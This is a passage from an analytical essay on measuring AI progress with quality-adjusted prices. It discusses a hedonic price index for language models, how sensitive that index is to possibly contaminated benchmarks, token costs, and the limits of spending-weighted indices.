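Here *p* is a model's price, *θ* is its capability, *β* is how much the log price rises with each unit of capability, and *δ* tracks the price in month *t* at constant capability. If *β* is 0.5 and the average model on sale improves by one unit while the average log price stays the same, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 0.5 in logs, or 39%.

The study places models on a capability scale using 4,605 benchmark scores and combines the scale with 21,024 posted prices, most of them from archived web pages. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7% a year. The main hedonic index fell by 40% a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 59%. The average posted price rose slightly over the period, so the 40% fall came entirely from the better models on sale.

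The fall was uneven, with half of it coming in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026. An earlier version of the paper, from August 2026, put the decline at 52% a year because it included one more month, whose prices came mostly from a different source. The median price change among models priced in both July and August was zero, so the extra fall reflected a change in the list of prices rather than in the market.

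The rate also depends on ten benchmarks that connect older models to newer ones on the capability scale. On six of them, models from different years scored differently even after allowing for overall capability. This could mean some models had seen the questions in training, though models from different years also differ in other ways. The study recalculated the index without these six benchmarks, using three ways of handling the uncertainty in each model's capability.

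| Treatment of uncertain capability estimates | Yearly fall, all ten benchmarks | Yearly fall, six removed |
|---|---|---|
| Draw random values from the likely range | 40% | 29% |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average for similar models | 53% | 30% |
| Treat the estimates as exact | 59% | 32% |

Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the order of the models (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but it did change the distances between them. As a result, the estimated value of an extra unit of capability also changed, roughly halving in the bottom row. With the six removed, two of the three confidence intervals include a fall of zero. This is the clearest practical case of the problem Lewis raised about the ECI, that a scale can rank models almost perfectly and still be unreliable for measuring how fast something changes.

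Correlation checks don't detect the problem. The capability scale correlates at 0.88 with models' release dates and 0.93 with the ECI, but *The Price of Intelligence* warns that "almost any competent capability measure would pass these checks". A stricter test compared the scale with models' answers to individual questions on five benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.73, and on chess puzzles it was only 0.10.

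A lower price per token doesn't guarantee cheaper work, because newer models may generate more tokens before they answer. If the price per token halves but a model uses four times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. The study couldn't establish whether the price of a completed task had risen or fallen, partly because it had token counts from only one point in time.

Tracking the cheapest way to reach a fixed score gives much higher figures. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that AI of a fixed quality is getting cheaper faster than any earlier transformative technology did. *The Price of Intelligence* cites that research as finding that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen thirteenfold each year since 2023. In logs, that is 2.56 a year, five times the main hedonic rate of 0.51.

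The thirteenfold fall applies to a buyer who switches at once to the cheapest adequate model, while the hedonic index covers the whole range of models on sale. The two figures also cover different periods, and the result depends heavily on the chosen score. Another study of the cheapest adequate models found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance.

The hedonic index gives every listing equal weight, whether or not anyone buys it, because public data don't cover spending over the whole period. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, weighting by use raised the estimated yearly fall in quality-adjusted prices from 86% to 95%. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but the difference suggests that customers moved to the models that offered the best value, as they did with drafting in the example above.

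### Money as a measure of progress

Lewis finds fault with every scale of AI ability and suggests that economic measures may be the least bad. The price customers will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, though it may not show how much more capable the new model is. Economic figures are also easier to act on, since most people can see why a doubling of unemployment would matter, but few know whether they should care about the ECI reaching 300.

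Revenue still can't be used to measure a model's ability. Lewis compares AI models with footballers, the greatest of whom run only slightly faster than ordinary professionals but can earn many times as much, perhaps because football gives most of its rewards to the winners. If customers similarly switch to whichever model is slightly better, a small improvement could multiply a company's revenue.

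Large improvements in AI can also have little visible effect on economic figures. Lewis suggests that programmers may have used their first gains from AI to make their work more pleasant instead of producing more. Tools and habits may also take time to catch up with what models can already do, which would put the economic effect well after the ability. So far, AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially, but any effect on employment is hard to detect.

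Prices are also imperfect evidence about technology because companies can change them for commercial reasons. A firm may sell below cost to win customers or raise its prices when a rival drops out. The index in *The Price of Intelligence* also uses list prices, so it leaves out private discounts. If discounts grew over the period, prices fell faster than the study found.

Spending weights work worst for new uses. Suppose customers in the earlier example also end up buying 60 units of a service that didn't exist at the start, at a price of 1 each. The Laspeyres index stays at 0.66, because nobody bought the service at first. The Paasche index requires a starting price, which the service didn't have, so economists sometimes substitute an estimate of the lowest price at which nobody would have bought it. If that price is 20, the Paasche index falls from 0.14 to 0.10, and if it is 100, the index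 falls to 0.04. The more a technology lets people do new things, the more its measured progress depends on such estimates.

A spending-weighted index gives no weight to unpaid uses. If people stop hiring translators because a free chatbot does the job, spending on translation falls, and so does translation's share of the index, just as AI becomes good at it. A proof of a long-open mathematical problem would also barely affect the index, since hardly anyone pays for one. A sample of present jobs and an index of present spending could therefore both miss much of what a new technology makes possible, even if every task and price in them were measured perfectly.
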